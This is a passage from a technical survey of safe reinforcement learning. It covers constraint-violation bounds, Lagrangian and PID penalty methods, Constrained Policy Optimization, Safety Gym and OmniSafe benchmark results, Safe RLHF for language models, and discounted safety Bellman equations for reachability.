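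Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, do not let safe episodes offset unsafe ones when they count violations. Their algorithm, FlexDOME, requires as input the slack of a safe policy, but not the policy itself. It tightens the limit by a margin that shrinks roughly as t^(−1/6), where t is the episode number. They prove that the learner's errors shrink at least as fast, so the sum of all excesses over the limit grows at most logarithmically.

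This protection reduces the reward earned during learning. FlexDOME's regret grows as T^(5/6) over T episodes, while the best algorithms without the protection achieve √T. After a million episodes, that is 100,000 against 1,000, ignoring constant factors. The theoretical margin was also too large to be practical, so in experiments with 20 states, 5 actions and 5 steps per episode, Zuo and colleagues multiplied it by 0.00001. Violations stayed near zero, but the theorem does not cover a margin that small.

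*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) extends the zero-violation result to learners with several goals, such as speed and low energy use. Its algorithm, CSTRL, keeps every policy it uses within the limit with high probability if it knows a strictly safe policy, even if it doesn't know that policy's constraint cost. If it doesn't know a strictly safe policy, the guarantee weakens to a constant total violation, even when such a policy exists.

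| Algorithm | What the learner must know | Proven violation | Can episodes cancel out? | Estimates a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | a strictly safe policy | zero in every episode | no | yes |
| OptPess-PrimalDual | the cost of a strictly safe policy | constant total | yes | yes |
| Triple-Q | that a strictly safe policy exists | zero total after very many episodes | yes | no |
| FlexDOME | the slack of a strictly safe policy | nearly constant total | no | yes |
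| CSTRL | a strictly safe policy | zero in every episode | no | yes |

Only Triple-Q is model-free. The others estimate transition probabilities, which allows them to calculate what a new policy would cost before they use it.

Small slack makes all of this harder. Liu and colleagues' regret bounds grow in inverse proportion to the slack, because a policy that is barely safe leaves little room to experiment. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024) proves that some dependence on the slack is unavoidable for any algorithm whose total violation grows more slowly than √T. The slack also matters if only the final policy has to be safe. According to *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026), requiring zero violation from that policy, instead of a small one, multiplies the number of episodes sufficient for learning by (episode length / slack)².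 For episodes of 10 steps, the factor is 100 at a slack of 1 and 10,000 at a slack of 0.1.

### Generalizing between states

The bounds so far treat every state as a separate problem, so they grow with the number of states. A learner that generalizes across states can learn the constraint with far fewer violations. For example, the cart that brakes fully from the middle of the track avoids the wall only up to a starting speed of about 1.414. If the learner has to classify 100 starting speeds, from 0.02 to 2.00 in steps of 0.02, 30 of them are unsafe. A learner that treats each speed separately must collide 30 times to identify them all. A learner that assumes a higher speed is never safer can test the speeds in increasing order, collide once at 1.42, and rule out all higher speeds.

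The saving comes entirely from the assumption. Suppose the track has a gap that a fast cart clears and a slow one falls into. A learner that has crossed it safely at speed 1.0 would wrongly conclude that 0.5 is safe as well. A learner using the barrier table would not make this mistake, because it never treats a harmless trial of one pair as evidence that another is safe.

Most practical methods use a neural network instead of a table, since a robot with continuous joint angles never visits exactly the same state twice. A network also generalizes between states, but its assumptions about which states are alike are implicit in its architecture and training. Nobody has stated these assumptions in a form that a proof could use, so the bound on exposure no longer applies. The network may reject many safe states after one collision, or accept an unsafe state after a series of harmless trials.

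A safety proof can still hold when the learner generalizes across states, if the assumption that allows this is explicit and true. Huang and colleagues assume that a small number of hidden features determine all the transition probabilities, so the learner can use experience in one state to learn about others. Their learner never violates the constraint on expected cost while exploring, even when there are too many states to list. It still needs a safe policy to start from, and it fits a model.

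Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, consider irreparable harm. Keeping total violation constant is then not enough, because the first violation may destroy the machine. They point out that results such as Liu and colleagues' also depend on regular resets, which are impossible once the machine is destroyed. Their learner can ask a mentor what to do instead of trying actions itself. To generalize, it relies on the explicit assumption that if the mentor's action was safe in one situation, it is nearly as safe in a similar one, with the difference in safety at most proportional to the distance between the situations.

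Even then, Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, a learner must either keep asking its mentor for help at a steady rate forever or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The learner can gradually stop asking only if the mentor's policy also belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. Its chance of catastrophe then approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks for help approaches zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends the result to learners that must also earn reward in environments where actions have permanent effects.

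## Training a policy under a cost limit

Most learners have no mentor to ask, and most robots have too many states for a table. For such systems engineers usually adopt the expected-cost constraint and train a neural-network policy π to

maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

Constrained policy optimization has to find a policy that maximizes J_R, the average total reward of an episode, while keeping J_C, the average total cost of an episode, at or below the limit d.

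A simpler idea is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward at every unsafe step. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) tried this in *Constrained Policy Optimization* on a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower zone. The robot incurred very high costs with a penalty weight of 1 and never learned to earn any reward with a weight of 5. A workable weight presumably lay in between, but nobody could have calculated it before training.

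### A penalty that adjusts itself

The algorithm trains the policy to maximize J_R − λ(J_C − d), where the Lagrange multiplier λ is a penalty weight. It updates λ after each batch of episodes.

λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_C − d))

Here α is a step size. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned penalty for violating the constraint, which rises while the cost is over the limit. Adding this penalty to a standard algorithm takes little extra code. One such algorithm is PPO (proximal policy optimization), which improves a policy in small steps, and adding the penalty to it gives PPO-Lagrangian.

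A small example shows how λ can go wrong. Suppose driving faster earns the cart one more unit of reward for each extra unsafe step per episode. Taking more risk then raises the penalized reward when λ is below 1 and lowers it when λ is above 1. Let each policy update change the average cost by 20(1 − λ), with d = 25 and α = 0.05. The first policy is cautious, with a cost of 5, and λ starts at 0. The last two columns show a variant explained below.

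| Round | Cost, plain multiplier | λ after the round | Cost, with proportional term | λ after the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| 3 | 45 | 1 | 45 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 45 | 2 | 35 | 1.75 |
| 5 | 25 | 2 | 20 | 1.13 |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 17.5 | 0.69 |
| 7 | 5 | 0 | 23.8 | 0.78 |
| 8 | 25 | 0 | 28.1 | 1.05 |

In round 3 the cost is 20 over the limit, but the plain multiplier has only reached 1, which stops the rise without reversing it. By round 5 the cost is back at the limit, but λ is still 2, so the policy becomes far more cautious than it needs to be. From round 2 onwards the pattern repeats every six rounds. The average cost over a cycle is exactly 25, yet a third of the policies exceed the limit by 20. A slower multiplier makes the overshoot worse. With α at a quarter of its value, the cost peaks at 66. In real tasks, extra risk usually brings diminishing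 returns, which dampens the swings, but there is also noise.

This happens because λ adds up past excesses. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, point out that this rule is what control engineers call a pure integral controller, which reacts late and overshoots. The standard remedy, the PID Lagrangian method of 2020, adds a term for the present excess e = J_C − d and another for its latest change.

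λ = max(0, K_P·e + K_I·(sum of past e) + K_D·(change in e))

The right-hand columns of the table use K_I = 0.05, K_P = 0.025 and K_D = 0, with a sum that cannot fall below 0. The swings die out, but the first peak of 45 remains because the proportional term raises the penalty only after the cost has exceeded the limit. Setting K_D to 0.025 would lower that peak to 35, because the derivative term raises the penalty in round 2, when the cost is at the limit and rising.

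Someone has to choose the three gains, and good values for one task may fail on another. *LOCU* (2026), a paper on problems with several constraints, found that a PID multiplier tracked the limits fairly steadily only in a narrow range of settings. Solving for the best multiplier at every round doesn't help either. Liu, Cen and colleagues (2022) explain in *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the best λ is infinite whenever the cost is above the limit and 0 whenever it is below, so an exact solution would switch the penalty fully on and off. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that avoids this on-off response, and reports mean costs within budget in all six of its test settings.

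Two other recent methods address the delay directly. ADRC, from Zhang and colleagues, estimates how the changing policy is disturbing the cost and cancels that disturbance before it builds up. It also replaces the fixed limit with a target that starts at the current cost and tightens gradually. With a starting cost of 100, a limit of 25 and a tightening rate of 0.1 per update, the target is still about 55 after 20 updates and 28 after 50. This target allows costs above the limit early in training in exchange for smaller swings later. In tests, ADRC cut the rate of violations by up to 74% and their size by up to 89%.

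*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) keeps the multiplier as it is and adds an immediate correction whenever the cost exceeds the limit. The correction depends on how sensitive the cost is to the policy's parameters. If the cost is 20 too high and changing a parameter by 1 changes the cost by 10, the limit is 2 parameter units away. If the same change alters the cost by only 1, the limit is 20 units away. An ordinary multiplier does not account for this distance and can overshoot when the limit is close. CSPO recovered faster than the methods it was compared with, but its correction is zero until a violation has occurred, so it shortens violations instead of preventing them.

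### Constrained Policy Optimization, step by step

Achiam and colleagues' Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) calculates a new multiplier at each update while searching for the best small change to the policy. It doesn't carry the multiplier over from the previous update.

CPO first runs the current policy π and estimates the cost advantage A_C(s, a) of each action. This is the expected future cost after taking action a in state s, minus the expected future cost of following π from s. If the cart's expected future cost is 3 under π, but 5 if it accelerates now, accelerating has a cost advantage of 2. Despite the name, a positive cost advantage is bad, because it means the action raises the expected cost.

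From these advantages CPO predicts the cost of a candidate policy π′ without running it.

J_C(π′) ≈ J_C(π) + (average of A_C(s, a)) / (1 − γ)

The average is over actions chosen by the new policy in states visited by the old one. The formula would be exact if the states also came from the new policy, but the learner has no data on those yet. If the old policy always braked early, its data include few of the states near the wall that a policy that brakes later would reach.

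To keep this error small, CPO allows only policies inside a trust region around the old one. It measures the distance between two policies by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities they give to each action, and requires the average distance to be at most δ. If the old policy brakes half the time in a given state, a divergence of at most 0.01 in that state means the new policy brakes between about 43% and 57% of the time.

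Even this smaller problem is too hard to solve exactly for a neural network. CPO therefore replaces the reward and the cost by straight-line approximations, and the distance by a quadratic one. For a change Δ in the policy's parameters, it solves

maximize g·Δ subject to c + b·Δ ≤ 0 and ½ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ.

The vectors g and b give the rates at which reward and cost change with each parameter. The scalar c = J_C(π) − d is the amount by which the current cost exceeds the limit, and the matrix H converts parameter changes into policy distance.

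Suppose the cart's policy has two parameters, one for its speed near the walls and one for its speed in the middle. Both raise reward at the same rate, so g = (1, 1), but only the first affects cost, so b = (100, 0). With δ = 0.01 and H equal to the identity matrix, the step can have a length of at most 0.141. Without a cost limit, the best step would raise both parameters by 0.1. If the current cost is 20 and the limit is 25, the first parameter can rise by only 0.05. CPO therefore raises the first by 0.05 and the second by 0.132, the most that the step length allows, and the predicted cost is 25.

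Now suppose the present cost is 45. To meet the limit, the first parameter would have to fall by 0.2, which is outside the trust region, so no permitted step satisfies the constraint. CPO then takes a recovery step, which ignores reward and reduces the predicted cost as much as the trust region allows. Here it lowers the first parameter by 0.141, which brings the predicted cost to about 31. The next update can then reach the limit. After either kind of step, CPO checks the proposed policy against the sampled data and shortens the step if the estimates violate a constraint.

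In the original experiments, on five combinations of simulated robot and task, CPO brought the cost close to the limit and mostly held it there. A plain multiplier with the same trust region usually ended up within the limit but exceeded it by a lot during training. In the circle task, the four-legged robot trained this way stayed near the limit until it learned to run, at around iteration 350, when its cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. In most of these tasks, CPO's cost included a network's prediction of whether the robot would soon enter an unsafe state. This added a safety margin, though CPO came close to the limit without it.

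### What the CPO bound permits

CPO became known partly for its guarantee. Achiam and colleagues prove that, if an update solves the trust-region problem exactly, the new policy's discounted cost is at most

d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)².

Here ε, the worst cost advantage, is the largest absolute value of the new policy's average cost advantage in any state. For γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the second term is 0.1414 × 0.99 / 0.0001, or about 1,400. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted cost of any policy is at most 1/(1 − γ) = 100. The theorem therefore allows an excess 14 times as large as the highest possible cost, so it gives no useful safety guarantee in this case.

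The term is so large because it multiplies two worst cases. A slightly different choice of action can lead the system into different states for the rest of the horizon, about 100 steps, and the bound uses the worst advantage for all of them. The formula then adds up that difference over another 100 steps. Reducing the permitted excess to 10 would require a δ of about 0.0000005, some 20,000 times smaller than the usual setting, and training would make hardly any progress. The original experiments used γ = 0.995, for which the same calculation gives an excess of about 5,600, while the maximum cost is 200.

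A smaller ε would tighten the bound, but we can't calculate ε from the data because it is a maximum over all states, including states the learner has never visited. The practical algorithm also solves the problem only approximately. Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, trace its errors to the limited sample of episodes, the linear and quadratic approximations, and the shortcut it uses to avoid inverting H, which has a row and a column for every parameter in the network. CPO may still perform well when the bound is empty, but only experiments can show whether it does.

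### The first large benchmark

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a set of 18 simulated tasks with safety constraints. A simple point robot, a car or a four-legged robot had to reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards such as forbidden areas and moving objects. The limit was 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode, and the layout changed at random with every episode.

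The benchmark compared PPO and TRPO, an older trust-region algorithm, with Lagrangian versions of both and with CPO. The table gives averages over all 18 tasks relative to unconstrained PPO, which scores 1 in every column. "Final excess" is how far the final policy's cost exceeded the limit, and "training cost" is the average cost per step over all of training.

| Algorithm | Reward | Final excess | Training cost |
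|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

CPO failed to meet its limit on nearly all tasks. With the four-legged robot, it finished training over the limit by slightly more, on average, than PPO, which ignored costs. This contradicted the 2017 results, and Ray and colleagues attributed the failure to approximation errors on tasks they considered harder. Their version of CPO also left out the network that predicted danger in the original experiments. The Lagrangian methods came close to the limit but earned only a quarter to a third of the reward. With the four-legged robot, PPO-Lagrangian earned almost no reward.

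Even a learner that met the limit throughout training could have taken 250,000 unsafe steps, because the simpler robots trained for 10 million steps and the limit allowed 25 unsafe steps per 1,000. All the algorithms tested were on-policy, meaning they learn only from episodes recorded with the current policy and then discard them. Ray and colleagues note that such a learner must keep experiencing unsafe events to keep learning about them.

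### Later results for final policies

Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, keeps many of the navigation tasks and adds running robots with a speed limit. Results on Safety-Gymnasium are available from OmniSafe, an open-source library of safe-learning algorithms. The table below shows the number of tasks for which OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* reports a mean cost of at most 25 after 10 million training steps.

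| Algorithm | Speed-limit tasks met (of 6) | Navigation tasks met (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | 6 | 0 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 5 | 3 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 5 | 2 |
| PPO with a PID multiplier | 6 | 2 |
| TRPO with a PID multiplier | 6 | 4 |
| PPO with early termination | 6 | 8 |

The kind of task mattered more than the algorithm. A running robot directly controls its speed at every step, whereas a navigating robot has to anticipate hazards in a layout it has never seen. CPO's mean cost was between 29 and 49 on every navigation task, so its failure on Safety Gym was not specific to one implementation.

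Early termination meets the limit only by ending an episode once the cost reaches 25. On five of the eight navigation tasks, its mean cost was exactly 25.00 with no variation, which suggests that every test episode ended that way. A simulator can stop an episode instantly, but a moving cart would first have to brake, and the learner was supposed to find out whether it can do so in time.

A policy whose mean cost is within the limit can also be useless or erratic. TRPO with a PID multiplier met the limit on one of the car's button-pressing tasks, but its reward was −0.31, compared with 17.5 for unconstrained PPO. PPO-Lagrangian's mean cost on one of the car's goal tasks was 21.7, with a standard deviation of 32.

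*Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) replaces the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty weight. Its method, IP3O, also rewards the policy for staying below the limit. This incentive fades as the predicted cost falls further, at a rate set by a parameter α. When the predicted cost is one unit below the limit, the incentive has 14% of its full strength at α = 0.5 but practically none at α = 0.1. A fixed weight can't oscillate, but the proof that IP3O solves the original problem requires the weight to be at least as large as the best Lagrange multiplier, which isn't known in advance.

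IP3O had the lowest violations overall on speed-limit tasks and on a second set of simulated tasks. On Safety-Gymnasium's navigation tasks, where Hazra and colleagues set α to 0.1, it earned more reward but often broke the limit. Such rankings also depend on the set-up. In the same comparison, FOCOPS and PCPO had difficulty meeting the limit with two of the running robots, while OmniSafe reports mean costs below 20 for both algorithms on those robots. Shorter training may explain part of the difference, since Hazra and colleagues trained for 2.5 million steps, a quarter as many as OmniSafe.

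### Cost during training

These final scores don't measure how much harm the learner did during training. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes that many benchmarks compare algorithms only by the final policy's reward and cost. The average cost over training, which Safety Gym also reported, measures total harm better, but it does not reveal oscillation. The cart's multiplier run above averages exactly 25 over each cycle, and a run that never exceeds the limit can have the same average.

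One remedy is to look at every training episode. OmniSafe did this for several algorithms on four tasks and found that PPO-Lagrangian's costs fluctuated strongly, with high extremes, while a PID multiplier reduced the extremes markedly. P3O, the penalty method on which IP3O builds, also fluctuated less than PPO-Lagrangian. But in OmniSafe's table of final policies, P3O exceeded the limit on all eight navigation tasks. A steadier training run does not guarantee a safer final policy, so a practitioner who cares about both has to measure each. Belouadah and colleagues also propose measuring how often the policy breaks the limit during training and how long it takes to return below it.

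### Limiting harmful answers from language models

Developers have applied the same multiplier to language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that people prefer, using a second network, the reward model, to predict those preferences. When people compare answers on a single score, they have to weigh helpfulness against harm themselves. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues published in 2023, instead has people judge independently which answer is more helpful and which is more harmful, and label each answer as safe or unsafe. The helpfulness judgments train the reward model, while the harm judgments and safety labels train a cost model, whose output is positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones. A Lagrange multiplier then raises the weight of the cost whenever the average cost is too high.

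Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of this training to Alpaca-7B, a small language model. The share of harmful answers to their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Violations during training matter less here than on a robot, because the harmful answers go to the cost model, not a user.

A limit on average cost can permit a harmful answer if very cautious answers offset it. If nine answers have a cost of −2 each and a tenth, with instructions for a dangerous act, has a cost of 10, the average is −0.8, which meets a limit of 0. This is possible because costs can be negative. If each step had a cost of 0 or 1, a safe step would add nothing to the total but could not reduce it. Rectified Policy Optimization, a successor to Safe RLHF, addresses this by penalizing the violation on each prompt separately, so that a refusal on one prompt no longer offsets harm on another.

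### When an average limit is the right requirement

An expected-cost limit suits harms that matter only in total, such as battery wear. It also suits training in a simulator, provided someone tests the final policy separately. In these cases, the multiplier is much better than a fixed penalty at finding the trade-off between reward and cost that corresponds to a limit people can understand.

A cost limit is a poor way to handle accidents, partly because the learner gains nothing from staying below the limit and so tends to let the cost rise to it. On the simplest tasks in the 2017 experiments, CPO held the cost almost exactly at the limit. An engineer who sets the limit d at 0.1 collisions per episode, intending it as a maximum, may get a policy that collides in one episode out of ten because that is faster.

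This kind of training also doesn't produce a learned safe set, because its cost estimates depend on what the current policy will do rather than what the safest policy could do. For example, the state p = 0.5, v = 0.8 is safe, but it gets a high estimate if the current policy tends to accelerate there. The estimate therefore doesn't show whether the state itself is safe, and reusing it for a different task with a different policy would be a mistake.

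Some researchers have tried to apply the limit to each state by learning a separate multiplier for each one. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that this worsens the oscillation, partly because the network that stores the multipliers extends high penalties from hazards to safe states nearby. The paper adds a penalty that responds immediately to violations, to make up for the multipliers' delay. Other methods keep the multiplier but replace the average cost with a learned estimate of the worst danger still to come.

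## Learning a value for the worst future outcome

The usual temporal-difference update adds up rewards, so a learner cannot use it to estimate the worst future danger, which is a maximum over time. Control engineers have a recursion for this maximum, but its original form is unsuitable for learning, and the usual modification introduces an error that makes some irrecoverable states look safe.

### The safety Bellman equation

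The worst danger from a state onwards is either the danger now or the worst danger from the next state onwards, whichever is larger. The safest policy picks the action with the best continuation, so

V(s) = max{h(s), min over actions of V(s′)},

where s′ is the state that the action leads to. This is the safety Bellman equation.

The safe set consists of the states where V is at most 0. None of these states is unsafe, and from each one at least one action leads to another state in the set, so the system can avoid violations forever by choosing such actions. If V(s) is above 0, either the state is already unsafe or every action leads to another state with V above 0 and a violation eventually occurs.

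Without the minimum over actions, the equation gives the safety value of one fixed policy. The sign of this value shows the states from which that policy stays safe, which can be far fewer than the states from which some policy stays safe. For example, if a cart always coasts, its only safe states are those where it is at rest.

Engineers who have equations of motion can solve for V on a grid. They divide the state space into cells, set V = h in each, and repeatedly apply the equation for V to every cell. After k rounds, V holds the worst danger within the next k steps. This method becomes impractical with many variables because it needs too many cells. With 100 divisions per variable, the cart needs 10,000 cells and a system with six variables needs a trillion. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, study a humanoid robot whose sensors and commands supply 123 numbers at every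 step, which would require 10²⁴⁶ cells.

A model-free learner replaces the grid with a neural network, usually a safety critic, for which the equation becomes

Q(s, a) = max{h(s), min over a′ of Q(s′, a′)}.

### Why learning needs a discount

The safety Bellman equation has more than one solution, so a learner can settle on a wrong one. Suppose h never exceeds 1 and the learner starts with an estimate of 5 for every state. Each update gives max{h, 5} = 5, so the estimate never changes, however much data the learner collects. The grid method avoids this by starting from h. A network can start low too, but its errors may push an estimate up at any time, and nothing in the equation brings it down again. Chen and colleagues warn that such false alarms can spread backwards from state to state and reinforce themselves.

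Fisac and colleagues solved this in 2019 with a discount factor. Imagine that the episode may end at any step. With probability 1 − γ it ends now, and only the present danger h(s) counts. With probability γ it continues, and the state gets the larger of h(s) and the value of the next state. Averaging the two cases gives

V(s) = (1 − γ)h(s) + γ max{h(s), min over actions of V(s′)}.

After each observed transition, the learner moves its estimate a little towards the right-hand side.

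The updates converge because each one shrinks the difference between any two estimates of V. If two estimates differ by at most 1 in any state, taking the minimum over actions cannot enlarge that difference, and neither can taking the maximum with h(s). Multiplying by γ then reduces it to at most γ. This property, called contraction, means that repeated updates bring all starting estimates to the same solution. If the learner updates every state in each round, reducing an initial error a hundredfold takes at most 44 rounds at γ = 0.9 and 459 at γ = 0.99.

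### Irrecoverable states that look safe

The discounted equation mixes the present danger signal into the value at every step, which can hide a future violation. Suppose a system has h = −0.5 until it inevitably reaches a state where h is permanently 0.2. The true V is 0.2 throughout. With γ = 0.9, the discounted value one step before the violation is 0.1 × (−0.5) + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.13. Two steps before, it is 0.1 × (−0.5) + 0.9 × 0.13 = 0.067, and n steps before, it is −0.5 + 0.7γⁿ.

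| Steps before the violation | True V | Discounted V, γ = 0.9 | Discounted V, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.130 | 0.193 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.067 | 0.186 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.010 | 0.179 |
| 4 | 0.2 | −0.041 | 0.172 |
| 33 | 0.2 | −0.478 | 0.002 |
| 34 | 0.2 | −0.481 | −0.003 |

With γ = 0.9, an exact solution to the equation would classify the system as safe four steps before an unavoidable violation. With γ = 0.99, this error starts 34 steps before the violation, and with γ = 0.999, it starts 337 steps before. For a robot that makes 50 decisions per second, 34 steps is about two thirds of a second.

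Discounting can add irrecoverable states to the learned safe set, but it never makes a safe state look unsafe. The discounted equation averages the correct right-hand side with h(s). Since h(s) is never larger than the correct right-hand side, the discounted value cannot exceed the true one. Mild violations are the easiest to miss. If the permanent signal in the example were 0.02 instead of 0.2, then at γ = 0.9 even the last state before the violation would get a value of −0.032 and be classified as safe.

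The same error occurs with the cart. At p = 0.8 and v = 0.8, its true V is 0.12. If the learner chooses an action every 0.05 time units, the cart passes the limit by the seventh step even under full braking. With γ = 0.9, the discounted value of this state is at most −0.014, so the learner would accept it as safe. With γ = 0.99, the discounted value under full braking is about 0.10, which is correctly positive.

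### Raising the discount factor and looking further ahead

The standard remedy is to raise γ towards 1 during training, so that learning is quick at first and nearly unbiased at the end. But for any γ below 1, a violation far enough ahead can still go undetected, and convergence slows as accuracy improves. Each update also propagates information about a violation back by only one step.

The method of Chen and colleagues, λ-Reachability, uses longer stretches of recorded experience. For a recorded state at time t, it draws a random number of steps n and computes the target

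y = max{h_t, h_{t+1}, …, h_{t+n−1}, b}.

The last term b is the current estimate of V at time t + n with probability δⁿ, and otherwise a number too low to affect the maximum. The setting λ determines the length of the stretches, which average 1/(1 − λ) steps. At λ = 0.99, the average is 100 steps, and a violation 40 steps ahead enters the target directly in about two thirds of the draws instead of passing back through 40 separate estimates.

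Chen and colleagues prove that the updates converge for any δ below 1, and that the solution approaches the true value as λ approaches 1. Stability and accuracy thus depend on different settings, whereas γ controls both in the older method. With λ and δ both at 0.99, each round roughly halves the errors, so seven rounds achieve what takes 459 rounds with an ordinary discount of 0.99. In the example above, the first irrecoverable state with the wrong sign would be 105 steps before the violation instead of 34. The proof also shows that the solution never exceeds the true value, so the error is still in the dangerous direction.

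The experiments used a Unitree G1 humanoid, with 37 joints in simulation and 29 on the physical robot. The researchers first trained a walking policy, then recorded 2,048 simulated robots for 1,000 steps each, disturbing them at the start of every episode. In the balance task, the danger signal was positive if the robot's base dropped below 0.2 metres or tilted by more than 45 degrees. A harder task added rough ground, and another had balls flying at the robot. In the physical tests, people pushed the robot or threw balls at it, and the researchers applied the values learned in simulation to the recordings.

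The table compares λ-Reachability at λ = 0.99 with one-step learning, in which γ rose from 0.9 to 0.99. The reference method learned directly from the worst signal that followed each state in complete recordings. "Warning" is the share of the time before a violation during which the value had already predicted it. "Missed" is the share of states in or leading to a violation that the value classified as safe. All figures are percentages.

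| Task | Warning, one-step | Warning, λ-Reachability | Warning, reference | Missed, one-step | Missed, λ-Reachability | Missed, reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, flat ground | 22.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 49.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Simulation, rough ground | 21.9 | 97.9 | 99.4 | 59.7 | 6.5 | 2.7 |
| Simulation, flying balls | 22.6 | 99.4 | 99.7 | 60.5 | 6.1 | 2.1 |
| Real robot, pushes | 62.1 | 80.9 | 84.4 | 45.2 | 20.3 | 19.9 |
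| Real robot, thrown balls | 13.5 | 73.6 | 79.6 | 72.2 | 30.5 | 23.2 |

In simulation, the longer targets accounted for nearly all the difference. Reducing λ to 0.5, an average of two steps, cut the warning on flat ground to 57%, and with λ = 0 the results were close to those of one-step learning.

The comparison on the real robot is less controlled because λ-Reachability was trained with extra loss terms that one-step learning did not have, including one that penalized sign errors. With those terms in place, raising λ from 0 to 0.99 still increased the warning for thrown balls from 41% to 74%. For pushes, λ = 0.5 gave the longest warning, at 84%. Chen and colleagues suspect that long targets suit predictable motion, such as the flight of a ball, better than noisy readings from the robot's own joints. When people pushed the robot, even the best setting missed about one in five of the states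 that were in a violation or led to one.

The method also estimates the value of the policy that produced the recordings rather than that of the safest policy, so careless driving in the recordings can make a safe state look irrecoverable. Chen and colleagues propose using their targets in algorithms that improve the policy and its value together, but they did not test this.

### Discounting without changing the sign

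In July 2026, El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues, in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, took a different approach. They multiply future danger by the discount factor instead of averaging it with present danger. They state their results for reaching a target and note that the case of avoiding danger is analogous. For one step at a time, that case is

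V(s) = max{h(s), γ · min over actions of V(s′)}.

In the example, with γ = 0.9, the states one to four steps before the violation now have values of 0.18, 0.162, 0.146 and 0.131. The value stays above 0 however far ahead the violation lies, because multiplying by a positive γ doesn't change the sign.

El-Hajj and colleagues prove that this update still shrinks errors by the discount factor in each round and has exactly one solution, which has the same sign as the undiscounted value. They also prove that calculations with discrete time steps approach this solution as the steps shrink. They leave open whether learning still converges when a neural network stores the values, because fitting the network after each round could undo this reduction in error.

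Their tests were small and used known equations of motion. In one, the double integrator, the same system as the cart, had to reach a target. Given unlimited time, it can do so from every state, so there is no boundary to check. The test that could check the sign used a simulated car with three state variables that drives at constant speed and has to steer around an obstacle. The learned boundary of the safe set closely matched the one computed by a grid solver.

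Wang and Zhang (2026) point out in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* that sign-preserving discounting shrinks values over long horizons, so the margin between safe and unsafe becomes small. At γ = 0.9, a state 100 steps before the violation in the example gets about 0.000005. A state that can stay safe forever gets exactly 0, since the weight on its negative signals fades to nothing. A network would have to tell these two numbers apart, and its output would no longer show how far inside the safe set a state lies. At γ = 0.99, the first number would be 0.073, which is much easier to distinguish from 0, but learning would again be slower.

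### Reward where safety is possible, least harm where it is not

A policy that only has to be safe could choose the action with the lowest Q. A policy that must also earn reward has to treat V as a constraint, but in an irrecoverable state no action satisfies V ≤ 0. Full braking and accelerating both violate the constraint, so a Lagrange multiplier for such a state would grow without bound.

Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning (RCRL), which Yu and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses different objectives for the two kinds of state. From a state in the safe set, the policy should maximize reward while keeping V at or below 0. From any other state, it should ignore reward and minimize V, the worst violation still to come. In an irrecoverable state, the cart should therefore brake as hard as it can.

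Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, identify several weaknesses in RCRL. It assumes that each action has only one possible outcome. When outcomes are random, almost every state may carry some risk, so a strict division into safe and unsafe states leaves very few safe ones. The worst violation is also a crude measure of harm, because it ignores how long the violation lasts. Suppose one policy takes the cart 0.12 past the limit and brings it straight back, while another leaves it there. Both have V = 0.12, so RCRL does not favor the first, and the policy it learns may never bring the cart back even when it could.

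Their algorithm, RESPO, therefore makes two changes. Outside the safe set it minimizes the discounted total of future costs, which is lower if the cart returns. And it replaces the strict division with φ(s), the probability that the safest policy will ever enter an unsafe state from s. With U(s) for the expected reward and C(s) for the expected total cost, the policy maximizes the average of

U(s)(1 − φ(s)) − C(s)φ(s),

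while a Lagrange multiplier pushes C(s) towards 0 to the extent that safety is possible. At φ = 0.2, the reward objective has a weight of 80% and the harm objective 20%.

Ganai and colleagues prove that when every action's outcome is certain, the best policy under this objective returns the system to the safe set at the lowest total cost, if a return is possible and γ is close enough to 1. They also prove that the algorithm converges to a locally optimal policy in systems with finitely many states and actions.

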